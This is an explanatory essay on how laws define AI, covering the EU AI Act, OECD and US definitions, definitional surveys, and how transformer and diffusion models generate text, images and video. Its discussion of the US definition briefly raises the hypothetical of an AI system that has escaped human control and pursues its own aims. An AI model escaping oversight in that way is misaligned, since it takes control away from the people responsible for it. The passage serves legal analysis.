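# Defining the Scope of AI Regulation: Language, Image and Video Models

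## What a legal definition of AI has to do

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation is the set of rules that governments make for the development, sale and use of AI. The European Union has a general statute, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Other governments have passed narrower laws or have so far issued only guidance and strategy papers. Whoever drafts these rules must decide which systems they cover, which has become harder since AI began to produce many kinds of content. Large language models (LLMs) write text in response to a prompt, and image and video generators usually work from a written description.

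One view is that the law needs separate definitions for language, image and video models, because a fake photograph and a page of dangerous instructions do different kinds of damage. The opposing view is that the models now share so much of their design, and companies combine them in single products so often, that the law could not maintain a distinction between them. Judging either view requires knowing what a statutory definition is meant to achieve and how well existing ones achieve it.

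### Scope and definition, model and system

The scope of a law sets what the law applies to, to whom, where and from what date. A legal definition is a separate clause that gives the meaning of a term used in the scope. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) gives "this regulation applies to AI" as an example of scope and "AI means..." as an example of a definition. Legislators can set a scope without defining AI. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video and other content for the public in mainland China. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel) notes that the measures contain no definition of AI.

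A model is the trained mathematical object, a structure and a very large set of numbers (its parameters) that together turn an input into an output. A system is the usable product built from one or more models by adding an interface, filters and other software. The difference decides who bears a duty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that obligations on a model fall on its developer, while obligations on a system can apply to the company that integrates or deploys it. If a small firm builds an abusive app on a freely available image model, a rule about systems applies to the firm, whereas a rule about models applies to the laboratory that trained the model. The boundary between a model and a system is often disputed.

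### Six requirements

Schuett sets out what any legal definition must do, then asks whether the term "AI" can do it. Legal scholars had mostly taken such requirements for granted, each picking a few. Schuett collected six, tracing four to legal principles and two to good legislative practice, and assessed existing definitions of AI against them. The paper first circulated in 2019, and its later version covers the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act.

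| Requirement | What it means | Where it comes from | Do existing definitions of "AI" meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Leaves out cases that the law has no reason to regulate | Principle of proportionality | No |
| Not under-inclusive | Leaves in the cases that the law exists to regulate | Effectiveness | No |
| Precise | One can tell clearly whether a given case falls under it | Legal certainty (EU), vagueness doctrine (US) | No |
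| Understandable | Follows ordinary language, so that non-experts can in principle apply it | Legal certainty, vagueness doctrine | Debatable |
| Practicable | One can decide a case with little effort, from information usually to hand | Good legislative practice | Debatable |
| Flexible | Survives technical progress | Good legislative practice | Yes |

Some of these requirements are legally binding, and a law that violates them can be void. Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union forbids the Union to go further than its objectives require, and EU courts insist that people be able to know exactly what their obligations are. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute violates due process when people of common intelligence have to guess at its meaning. A law that ignores practicability or flexibility is not void for that reason, but it clogs the courts and needs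 constant amendment.

Whether a legal definition of AI covers too much or too little depends on the law's purpose. A law meant to stop fake nude photographs is too broad if it also covers text-only chatbots, but those chatbots are the central case for a law meant to keep people from getting instructions for a weapon. Much of the argument over language, image and video models is about which purpose a given law has.

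Schuett argues against using "AI" as a scoping term mainly because its definitions are too broad and too vague. Definitions based on the ability to achieve goals cover game-playing programs, which do not need regulation. They can also miss systems that are dangerous because they work badly. A self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians is failing at its goal, so on a literal reading it is not intelligent. Many definitions are also imprecise because they compare the machine with human intelligence, itself a disputed notion, or replace the word "intelligence" with "goal" without resolving the difficulty. The only requirement the definitions clearly meet is flexibility, since some are decades old and still usable.

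Although courts deal with vague words every day, Schuett argues that "AI" is among the vaguest, and that leaving its meaning to judges only changes who has to solve the problem. Schuett concedes that common-law lawyers, who are used to definitions that grow case by case, may be less troubled by this than civil-law lawyers. The Commission's 2021 draft did use a single definition of AI, but Schuett regarded it as an "empty shell" and held that the draft's scope really depended on two annexes, one listing technical approaches and the other listing high-risk applications.

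That second answer has aged. The definition in the final Act no longer refers to a list of techniques, so the general wording now has to carry weight that the annex once carried. Schuett also calls the verdicts in the table subjective, and they concern the older texts. The complaint about human intelligence, for one, does not apply to the definitions that now matter most, which avoid the word. The complaint about breadth does. (Schuett's own remedy is to drop "AI" from the scope and name the risky techniques, applications and capabilities instead.)

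### The broad definitions, element by element

Three texts account for much of the current wording. The oldest comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich democracies. Its 2019 definition covered systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives set by humans. The US Congress adopted this definition almost word for word in title 15, section 9401(3) of the U.S. Code (*Definitions*, 2021). The OECD revised its definition on 8 November 2023, in part to keep up with generative AI, according to the background to its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. Article 3(1) of the AI Act closely follows the revised version and has applied since 2 February 2025.

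| Element | OECD, revised 2023 | EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | U.S. Code, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it runs on | "machine-based system" | the same | the same |
| Autonomy | Varies between systems | "varying levels of autonomy" | Analyses its inputs "in an automated manner" |
| Learning after release | Varies between systems | Optional ("may exhibit adaptiveness") | Not mentioned |
| Objectives | "explicit or implicit" | the same | "human-defined" |
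| Inference | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | the same | Uses "model inference" to formulate options |
| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, as examples | the same | Predictions, recommendations or decisions |
| Effect | Outputs can influence physical or virtual environments | the same | Outputs influence real or virtual environments |

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), issued in final form on 29 July 2025 after a draft earlier that year, interpret the European definition broadly. According to a summary by AOC, a Catalan public body for digital administration, "machine-based" covers all hardware and software, including quantum computers, and autonomy means only some degree of independence from human involvement. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission expects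 to revise them as new cases come up, according to SCL's note for technology lawyers, *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition*.

A video generator meets the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). It is machine-based because it runs on computers. Once the user has typed a prompt, it works out millions of pixel values without further help, which is enough autonomy because the definition requires only "varying levels". The prompt supplies an objective, and the model infers which frames to produce from the prompt and from parameters set during training. The frames are content, and a clip posted online influences a virtual environment. The same reasoning applies to image and text generators, because no element of the definition depends on the kind of content produced.

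The same exercise gives much the same result for products that differ in almost every way a regulator might care about:

1. a text-only LLM;
2. a multimodal chat model, meaning one that handles several kinds of content, which outputs text and images;
3. an image-only generator;
4. a text-to-video generator;
5. an image upscaler, which enlarges and sharpens an existing picture;
6. a language model that generates text by diffusion, that is, by starting from noise and removing it in steps;
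7. a nudification app, which makes fake nude pictures of real people and which its maker built by lightly retraining an open image model;
8. a spreadsheet formula that scores job applicants.

Setting the formula aside, everything on the list easily meets the OECD and EU definitions. That includes the upscaler, which few people would think needs an AI law, and the nudification app, which most would want the law to cover.

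It is less certain that the US text covers generators, because it lacks the word "content". Matt O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, observed that the older OECD formula, which lists predictions, recommendations and decisions, arguably leaves out systems that generate content. But engineers use "prediction" more broadly than most people do. As Weitzel explains, it covers an estimate of any unknown piece of data. A language model predicts the next word, and an image model trained by diffusion learns to predict what a degraded picture looked like before the damage. In this sense, every generator makes predictions. Executive Order 14179 of January 2025 also supports the broader reading, since it adopts the statutory definition and calls for AI systems free of "ideological bias", which would be strange if the definition excluded chatbots. The broader reading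 seems better, but the dispute hardly matters to whether text, image and video generators should be treated separately, since each reading either includes all three or excludes all three.

Weitzel also worries that the phrase "human-defined objectives", taken literally, would mean that a system that had escaped human control and was pursuing its own aims no longer counted as AI in law. Weitzel thinks the newer phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" has the same problem, because an implicit objective is one that the explicit objective implies. This reading seems strained, since "implicit" can naturally describe an aim that nobody wrote down but that training produced anyway.

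### A formula in a spreadsheet

In 2017, after pressure from civil society groups, the New York City Council created a task force on the city's growing use of AI. The task force got stuck on how to define its subject, "automated decision systems". O'Shaughnessy recounts that at one hearing, a city agency objected that the proposed definition was so broad it might include simple calculations, such as spreadsheet formulas. By the end of its eighteen months, the task force had narrowed its goal from examining how the city used such systems to defining which ones needed oversight.

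The agency had a point, as a simple hiring formula shows. Suppose a personnel officer uses a spreadsheet to give each applicant two points per year of experience and three for a relevant degree, then sort them by score. The spreadsheet runs on a machine and has an explicit, human-defined objective. Its output is a score, which is effectively a recommendation and influences who gets an interview. It also has a little autonomy, because nobody checks the arithmetic. Inference is the only remaining part of the definition that could exclude the formula.

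The three texts diverge somewhat here. The OECD's definition is the easiest for the spreadsheet formula to satisfy, because the OECD counts "knowledge-based approaches", in which experts write down the rules, among the techniques that normally belong to AI, and a personnel officer's points scheme is a very simple example. The US definition has a second sentence, under which AI systems perceive environments, turn those perceptions into models by automated analysis and then use the models. The officer did the modelling for the spreadsheet mentally, so the US definition excludes the formula if that sentence states conditions, but probably includes it if the sentence only describes what AI systems usually do.

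For the EU, the relevant passage is Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which Weitzel quotes as stating that the capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". Adding up points that a person chose looks like basic data processing, so the formula most likely falls outside the definition. If the officer instead obtained the weights by running a statistical regression on the records of past employees and pasted the results into the same cell, the formula would look and run the same. But the weights would have been learned from data, and a lawyer could argue the case either way.

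Weitzel regards the recital as incoherent. The argument goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that a machine that can only read, write and shift symbols on a paper tape can carry out any computation. On this argument, every LLM is basic data processing in bulk, and nothing transcends basic data processing. A chart converting cups to litres infers in this sense, and so does a sundial. The mathematics is right, but it doesn't establish Weitzel's conclusion, because a court can still ask whether a person wrote a system's rules or a program extracted them from data. Weitzel recommends something close to this test, advising legislators to give up on "inference" and look at how a system learns. That would leave expert-written systems outside the law, however much damage they do.

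Simple systems can do a good deal of harm. O'Shaughnessy cites the British algorithm that derived school grades from teachers' assessments and historical data in 2020, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. It used decades-old statistical methods, but it raised the same questions of bias and transparency as far more complex systems, and senior officials resigned over it. O'Shaughnessy therefore wants regulators to start with a broad definition and narrow it only where enforcement requires it or where a harm is peculiar to complex systems. A definition that includes spreadsheets may have the right scope for a law on fair hiring but would be absurdly broad for one on synthetic media. The New York agency therefore read the definition correctly, but its objection did not by itself show that the definition was wrong.

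### A hundred definitions

Weitzel's review shows how common these problems are. It covers one hundred regulations, laws, national strategies and international agreements from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies, and it codes every definition word by word. Thirty-two of the documents do not define AI, including the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and the G7's framework for its Hiroshima process on advanced AI, so the review compares sixty-eight definitions. The sample is broad, drawn from news reports, trackers and law firms' alerts, but Weitzel does not claim that it is complete.

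| Element | Documents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Autonomy or decision-making | 54 |
| A "system" | 48 |
| A particular substrate, such as a machine | 48 |
| Learning or adapting | 46 |
| Generating outputs | 42 |
| Imitating a human attribute | 36 |
| Objectives | 33 |
| Inference or reasoning | 31 |
| A specific technical method | 17 |

Weitzel finds that a quarter of the jurisdictions define AI so broadly that a dollar-store calculator or a sundial would count. Under the EU wording, Weitzel argues, Microsoft Word qualifies because it corrects spelling unasked and predicts the ends of sentences, and the game Minecraft qualifies because it generates its world from a model. Some of the examples are debatable, since a sundial doesn't "infer" anything in a meaningful sense, but it is hard to argue that word processors with predictive text fall outside Article 3(1). Only fourteen of the definitions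 mention "content", and Weitzel considers the term too broad to exclude anything. It is the one word in the standard definitions that was written with text, image and video generators in view, yet it doesn't distinguish them from each other and barely distinguishes them from other software.

Narrow definitions have the opposite problem, because they can miss systems the law should cover. Weitzel imagines a law on abusive images that defines AI in terms of generative adversarial networks, the usual method of making synthetic pictures in 2018. By 2024 most image generators used diffusion, so the law would have missed them. Weitzel thinks the choice between too broad and too narrow a definition depends on the field. Rules on autonomous weapons should lean broad, because developers will look for ways around them and a single evasion could be terrible, while rules on telemarketing can be narrow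 and specific.

*How VADER is your AI?* (Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues, 2024) scores definitions of AI using a scheme built on seven premises, including that a definition should be neutral between technologies, include all AI techniques and exclude computing that is not AI. It tests each definition against examples of AI, other computing and work outside computing. None of the proposals it scored, from the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and Brazil, was rated appropriate for regulation. The EU text was again the 2021 draft, which covered all mathematical optimisation, so its score does not apply to the Act as passed. Schuett, Weitzel, and Bezerra and colleagues used quite different methods, but all found over-inclusion to be a central fault.

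An unclear definition may matter little in practice. Lawyers at Linklaters, writing in Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"*, complained that the Commission's guidelines leave much unclear, but doubted that this makes much difference. They called the AI Act "inch wide; mile deep". Its heavy duties apply to prohibited practices, high-risk uses and general-purpose AI, and the technology behind those will usually be an AI system on any reading. Weitzel similarly concedes that the looseness of the word "system" seldom matters unless a high-risk use is involved. If so, the definition of AI is only a first test, and the duties of a company selling an image generator depend mostly on how the law distinguishes classes of model.

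### How general-purpose models come into scope

Schwab and colleagues have mapped that inner layer for general-purpose AI (GPAI), the AI Act's term for models with significant generality that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. They covered the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Australia, Brazil, Nigeria and South Korea. None of the twenty has a developer at the technical frontier, so the sample excludes the United States and China. The team read the original text of every instrument in force, adopted or proposed up to 30 July 2026, and kept the 101 that dealt with GPAI or with risks specific to it.

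Forty-two of the 101 define the class of models that they address, or something equivalent. The other fifty-nine set out to govern general-purpose models without stating what one is. Across the whole sample there are 52 definitions, and seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one (South Africa, Peru and Switzerland have none). Schwab and colleagues sorted these definitions by the mechanism that brings a model or system into scope:

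- **A written description.** Anything that matches the words is in.
- **A capability threshold.** The model crosses a number, such as an amount of training compute or a count of parameters.
- **The context of use.** The answer depends on how or where somebody deploys the model.
- **Designation.** A public authority formally names the system.
- **The kind of output.** The test is what sort of content comes out, whatever the breadth of tasks.

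Fifteen of the seventeen jurisdictions rely only on description, on the kind of output, or on both. The EU and South Korea add a capability threshold and a power of designation, and South Korea also adds context of use. In most jurisdictions, a company must therefore judge for itself whether a description fits its product, with the uncertainty that Schuett and Weitzel criticize. In the EU and South Korea, a numerical threshold or an official decision can settle at least part of the question.

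Surprisingly, just over two thirds of the definitions of general-purpose AI do not mention generality, and instead convey breadth by listing types of content. Eighteen of the 52 mention none of the six features that Schwab and colleagues looked for, which were large scale, a variety of tasks, training on vast unlabelled data, use as a foundation for other systems, advanced performance and potential for high impact. These eighteen define generative AI purely by what it produces. Canada, Nigeria and Taiwan have only definitions of this type.

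A definition that lists text, images, audio and video puts a chatbot and an image-only generator in the same class, regardless of how versatile each is. A definition based on whether a system can perform a variety of tasks may well separate them. The two approaches can therefore classify the same product differently, although the literature tends to treat them as roughly equivalent.

The definitions are also unclear about which layer of technology they cover. About half describe a model, and only four describe a system in the AI Act's sense. Eight more use the word "system" but list properties that belong to models. Only the EU distinguishes between models and systems in binding law. Elsewhere, a developer often cannot tell whether a rule applies to training a model, selling a product built on it, or both.

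Only five of the twenty binding instruments in the sample define general-purpose AI or a similar category: the EU's AI Act, Korea's 2025 Framework Act and its 2026 enforcement decree, a 2024 Australian online safety standard, and a 2025 resolution of Brazil's National Council of Justice on the use of AI in courts. The other fifteen impose duties without defining such a category, while nearly half of the non-binding instruments define one.

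These figures come from a purposive sample that leaves out the countries where most of the leading models come from, including the US, where some state statutes define "frontier" models by training compute. The six features also derive partly from the AI Act, which makes it less impressive that only the EU covers all six. Neither limitation undermines the finding that legislators commonly list content types when they mean to describe a general technology. Schwab and colleagues also reran their main results without the twelve instruments that rely solely on an output-based definition, and the overall pattern held.

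In practice, legislators who want a more precise definition than "AI" can choose from a handful of tests, and many laws combine several. They can name a technology, such as large language models, or describe a general capability, as the AI Act does for general-purpose models. They can set a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. They can also define systems by the kind of content they produce, or prohibit a function, such as making nude images of real people, regardless of the software used.

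## How text, image and video generators work

Naming a technology looks like the simplest of these tests, because an engineer with access to a model can check what it consists of. A drafter would probably name "transformer" and "diffusion". Because of how the two techniques work, they no longer correspond to text and pictures respectively, as they roughly did a few years ago.

### Transformers and next-token generation

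A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. During training, a computer adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs fit the examples. The transformer is one design for such a network, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, proposed for translating between languages. It works in six steps:

1. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For English and German, the 2017 team used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000.
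2. The network turns each token into a list of numbers (512 of them in the basic version). It adds a pattern that marks the token's position, because the rest of the design takes no account of order.
3. In the attention step, the network updates each token's numbers with information from other tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones.
4. A small sub-network processes each token's numbers separately.
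5. The network repeats steps 3 and 4, and each repetition is a layer. The original had six layers for reading the source sentence and six for writing the translation.
6. The output stage turns the last layer's numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

For the attention step, the network computes three shorter lists from each token's numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query by another's key, number by number, and adds up the products. The sum is a score, which is high when the two match. The full calculation is

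$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are tables of all the queries, keys and values, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and softmax is an operation that turns scores into weights adding up to one. Take the words "river burst its bank", and suppose that the scaled scores of "bank" against "river", "burst" and "its" are 2, 1 and 0. Ignoring the score of "bank" against itself, the weights come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The new numbers for "bank" therefore draw mostly on "river", which helps to separate this sense of the word from the financial one. Nothing in the formula is specific to language, and it would work equally well if each row of the tables stood for a piece of a photograph.

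To write text, an LLM computes a probability for each possible next token, a program picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, give the standard formula for the probability of a whole text of $L$ tokens:

$$p(x)=p(x^1)\prod_{i=2}^{L}p(x^i\mid x^1,\dots,x^{i-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Engineers call this autoregressive generation. The network blocks attention to later positions so that each prediction depends only on earlier tokens. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes two drawbacks of this method. A text of a thousand tokens needs a thousand runs of the model, one after another, and the model can't correct a token once it has written it.

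### Diffusion

Diffusion produces the whole output at once, then improves it in steps. The idea dates from 2015, but *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) first showed that it could make high-quality pictures.

Training begins by damaging real pictures. Ho and colleagues defined 1,000 levels of random noise, from barely visible to overwhelming. At the last level the original picture contributes with a weight of less than 1%, so what remains is essentially static. For each training example, a program picks a picture $x_0$, a noise level $t$ and some random noise $\epsilon$, and blends them into a noisy picture $x_t$. The network, written $\epsilon_\theta$, receives the noisy picture and the level and has to estimate the noise. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

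$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2\right]$$

which is the average squared difference between the real noise and the estimate.

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure static. In each round, the network estimates the noise in the image, and the program removes a small part of the estimated noise and adds a little fresh noise. After 1,000 rounds, the result is a picture that resembles the training data, ideally without copying any one example. The 2020 model took no instructions. In current generators, the prompt influences every round, usually through a form of attention between the picture and the prompt's words, as *Beyond Few-Step Inference* (2026) explains.

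Running diffusion on raw pixels takes a lot of computation, so most systems first compress the picture with a separate network, run the diffusion on the compressed version, called a latent, and then expand the result. One common setup compresses a 256-by-256-pixel colour picture from 196,608 numbers to 4,096. Nearly all large image and video generators now work on latents, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026).

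Diffusion is a procedure that can use many kinds of network to estimate the noise. Kuleshov and colleagues write that it specifies how to train a network and sample from it, "not its architecture". A transformer is one such kind of network, and its alternatives are other kinds of network. The alternative to diffusion is next-token generation. A statute that treated "transformer" and "diffusion model" as mutually exclusive classes would therefore be mistaken, because a model can belong to both.

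Ho and colleagues used a U-Net, which shrinks a picture in stages and then enlarges it again. It does this mostly through convolution, which combines each point with its neighbours. Their U-Net also used some attention at one stage, so even in 2020 people could have disagreed about whether the leading image generators had a transformer's central component.

### Images and video as tokens

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied a standard transformer to images by cutting each image into square patches and treating the patches as words. An image of height $H$ and width $W$ with patches of side $P$ yields $HW/P^2$ tokens, so a 512-by-512 image with 16-pixel patches becomes 1,024 tokens. Their model, the Vision Transformer, only sorted images into categories. It did slightly worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images,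 but matched or beat them when trained on up to 303 million. Convolutional networks have built-in assumptions about images that the transformer lacks, and large-scale training made up for this.

In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) replaced the U-Net in a diffusion model with a transformer. Their Diffusion Transformer cuts a compressed version of the image into patches and turns each patch into a token, which gives 256 tokens for a 256-by-256 image at the finest setting they tried. The transformer then estimates the noise in each patch. The largest version beat all earlier diffusion models on a standard image benchmark, and they concluded that the U-Net's special structure was not crucial. They still used a convolutional network to compress the images and called the whole pipeline a hybrid.

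This hybrid is now the usual design for image generators. *InstructionCrafter* (2026) lists the image models Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX and the video models Open-Sora, CogVideoX and Wan among those built on diffusion transformers. *AttentionBender* (2026) reports that leading systems have moved from U-Nets to diffusion transformers.

Video adds time as a third dimension. The model treats a clip as a block of frames, and a token represents a small patch of the picture over a short stretch of time. Attention across space and time helps keep a face or a car consistent from one frame to the next. Its memory use grows rapidly with the number of frames, so many designers compress the video along the time dimension as well.

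Veo 3, Google's text-to-video system, follows this pattern. According to Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report*, a transformer-based network removes noise from compressed video and compressed sound together. Veo 3.1 Lite, from April 2026, is based on the same system (Google DeepMind, 2026). A month later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) described another video generator as "a transformer-based model" and cited the 2017 paper on translation. A law written with chatbots in mind that applied to "transformer-based" models would therefore also cover this product, which turns text, images, sound and video into new video.

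### Images by next-token prediction, text by diffusion

Some image generators use next-token prediction, as LLMs do, instead of diffusion. Next-token prediction needs a finite vocabulary, but image patches vary endlessly, so a tokenizer first replaces each patch with an entry from a fixed list. The transformer then predicts the entries in order, and a decoder turns them back into pixels. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes LlamaGen, which uses a standard LLM architecture and can match diffusion models at generating images. VAR, also described in the survey, is faster because it predicts a coarse version of the image first and then finer ones. Chameleon and Emu3 put text and image tokens into a single stream, so one network can both read text and generate images.

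Several recent models go further in merging text and image generation. *LongCat-Next* (2026) introduces an openly released model that handles text, vision and audio with a single objective, predicting the next token. *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026) starts from a finished LLM, keeps its output layer for text and adds a second output layer for image tokens. The resulting LLM and image generator share one set of parameters, so a legal definition could not separate them at any point in the network. Other designs combine next-token prediction with diffusion. *BLIP3o-NEXT* (2025) turns a picture into 729 tokens, has a transformer predict them one after another, and then uses a diffusion model to fill in the fine detail.

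Diffusion has also spread to text. Words cannot be made slightly noisier the way pixels can, so a common solution is to treat blanking out words as the noise. Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters, to fill gaps in text where a program had replaced a random share of the tokens with placeholders, anywhere from almost none to all of them. To answer a question, LLaDA starts with a reply of only placeholders and predicts all the missing tokens at once. The program keeps the predictions with the highest confidence and blanks the rest, and the model predicts those again.

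LLaDA's network is a plain transformer that differs from an ordinary LLM's mainly in not blocking attention to later words. It scored 65.9% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against 65.4% for Meta's LLaMA3 8B, a conventional model of the same size that was trained on over six times as much text. On BBH, a set of harder reasoning tasks, LLaDA scored 49.8% and LLaMA3 57.6%. Nie and colleagues take these results as evidence that the abilities of LLMs don't depend on writing from left to right, and the comparison supports that conclusion for models of this size.

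Larger versions followed within a year. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach to 100 billion parameters, and *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) presents another successor, which also uses a transformer. The company Inception sells a diffusion LLM called Mercury. In June 2026 Google released DiffusionGemma. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (*DiffusionGemma*, 2026) compare it to image generators that start with visual static. The model begins with 256 random tokens and refines them together. This typically takes 12 to 16 rounds, according to Google's documentation, while a conventional LLM would need 256 runs for the same amount of text. DiffusionGemma is faster than the standard Gemma 4 on a single user's hardware, but its output is lower in quality.

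Text diffusion is still uncommon, and nobody has yet scaled it to the size of the largest conventional LLMs. But how easily developers can switch to it matters to people drafting regulation. Google made DiffusionGemma by continuing to train an existing Gemma model. NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion can generate text either by diffusion or token by token using the same parameters, so whether it is "diffusion-based" depends on a setting the user chooses when running it.

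### Text models without full attention

Attention compares each token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. State-space models avoid this by keeping a fixed-size summary that they update with each token. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, describes them as one of several newer designs that need less computation than standard transformers. Another is Google DeepMind's Griffin, which relies on only some of the preceding tokens. It performed about as well as comparable transformers after training on less than a sixth as many tokens.

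It is unclear whether a court would call Griffin transformer-based. Griffin combines a running summary with attention, one of the transformer's main components, but its attention covers only nearby words, whereas the original transformer was distinguished by its unrestricted attention. A mixture-of-experts model, which passes each input through only part of the network, is easier to classify because it is normally still a transformer.

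### What the labels pick out

The table sets the main designs against what they produce. The examples are not exhaustive.

| Network and procedure | Text | Images | Video | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, next token | Gemma 4 and most other LLMs | LlamaGen, LongCat-Next | Emu3 | Translation (the 2017 original) |
| Transformer, diffusion | LLaDA, DiffusionGemma | Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX | Veo 3, Wan | Proteins (ESM3) |
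| Transformer, both procedures | Nemotron Diffusion | BLIP3o-NEXT | – | – |
| Transformer, neither procedure | – | – | – | Sorting pictures (Vision Transformer) |
| U-Net, diffusion | – | Ho and colleagues' 2020 model | Early video generators | – |
| State-space or similar layers | Mamba, Griffin | – | – | DNA sequences |

The terms "transformer-based" and "diffusion-based" each cover some generators of text, images and video. "Transformer-based" also covers models that generate no media. A law that used either term to mean "language model" or "image generator" would therefore cover the wrong products.

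### A sample clause

A legislature worried about chatbots and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of people) might regulate any "transformer-based model trained on large datasets". That definition would cover most of the products the legislature had in mind, but also many others.

- **Translation software.** The first transformer was a translation program, which its makers trained on up to 36 million pairs of sentences.
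- **Image classifiers.** The Vision Transformer learned from as many as 303 million pictures, but can only say whether a photograph shows, for example, a dog or a flower.
- **Protein and DNA models.** ESM3, which designs proteins, has up to 100 billion parameters, and the Nucleotide Transformer learned from more than a trillion tokens of DNA. A law on biological risks might want to cover both, but a law on chatbots and deepfakes has no reason to.
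- **Weather models.** Turner, Diaconu and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps*, mention weather forecasting among the uses of diffusion. Any forecasting system that has a transformer for its network falls under the clause, since weather archives are certainly large.

The clause also misses image generators that use a U-Net, including earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, and text models with state-space layers. It is unclear whether it covers the hybrids. The word "large" does not help, because training sets are measured in different units. Thirty-six million sentence pairs, 303 million images and LLaDA's 2.3 trillion tokens are all large by some standard. A threshold based on training compute would at least provide a common unit.

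The drafter could add "that generates text, images or video". This would exclude the image classifier, the protein models and most weather models, but not the translation software. The only remaining effect of "transformer-based" would then be to exempt generators that use other kinds of network, and it is hard to think of a reason why the law should allow a deepfake made by a U-Net but ban the same deepfake made by a transformer. Listing more architectures would close that gap only until a new one appeared, which is how Weitzel's imagined law on generative adversarial networks became obsolete.

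Outsiders would also have trouble applying the clause. When OpenAI launched its Images 2.0 model in April 2026, it described the model as "GPT for images" and declined to specify whether it used diffusion, next-token prediction or a hybrid, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, released with the model's successor in September, covers training data and safety tests at length but does not describe the architecture. A regulator could demand this information, but a customer or victim who wanted to know whether the law applied could not. Under Schuett's standard of practicability, such information should usually be readily available.

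Developers know which architecture their models use, and they could change it to avoid a law that names the transformer. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn warn that rules based on training compute may push developers away from compute-heavy designs such as transformers for reasons unrelated to safety. Naming the transformer in the law would have that effect more directly. Moving a leading LLM to a different architecture would take a lot of work, so the largest companies might not do it. Small firms that build on free models could simply choose one that the definition doesn't cover.

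Architecture is easier to verify than "intelligence" as a legal criterion, because an auditor with access to the code can usually tell whether a network contains attention layers. It would suit a technical standard about the networks themselves, such as one on how to measure their memory use. It is less suited to a law about what models produce or what people do with them, because architecture is only loosely connected to the harm.

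### The eight test systems

The table specifies how each of the eight products from the previous section is built, so that later tests apply to the same systems. Where designs vary in practice, it gives a typical one. The last two columns show whether the sample clause or the label "diffusion-based" would cover each system.

| System | Construction | Sample clause | "Diffusion-based" |
|---|---|---|---|
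| 1. Text-only LLM | A transformer that predicts one token after another | Yes | No |
| 2. Multimodal chat model | One transformer with a shared stream of text and image tokens, like LongCat-Next | Yes | Only if a diffusion stage finishes the images |
| 3. Image-only generator | A diffusion transformer working on patches of a compressed image, like FLUX | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Text-to-video generator | A diffusion transformer working on patches that span space and time, like Veo 3 | Yes | Yes |
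| 5. Image upscaler | A U-Net that adds detail to a small picture by diffusion | Probably not | Yes |
| 6. Diffusion language model | A transformer that fills in or corrects many tokens at once, like LLaDA | Yes | Yes |
| 7. Nudification app | An open image diffusion model, lightly retrained on nude pictures, plus a simple interface | Depends on the open model | Yes |
| 8. Spreadsheet formula | A sum with weights that a person chose | No | No |

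Some chat products that look like the second system pass the user's request to a separate image model, which raises questions about who is responsible for what. The upscaler is probably outside the clause, but its U-Net may contain some attention, as the 2020 U-Net did.

The nudification app is the clearest example of what is wrong with the clause. If its maker started from Stable Diffusion 3, the app contains a transformer. If the maker started from an earlier version with a U-Net, the app most likely falls outside the definition. Yet the two apps could have the same interface and produce equally convincing pictures of the same person. Even in the first case, the maker could point out that the retraining needed only a small collection of images and that another company had trained the model on a large dataset.

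## How the harms of text, image and video models differ

Two nudification apps built on different neural networks can harm the same person in the same way, so a drafter may do better to start from the harm than from the technology. Text models and image or video models cause somewhat different harms, as the case for defining them separately assumes, but several harms that people associate with one kind of content depend more on a model's capability or on how a company uses it.

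### Hacking and biological weapons

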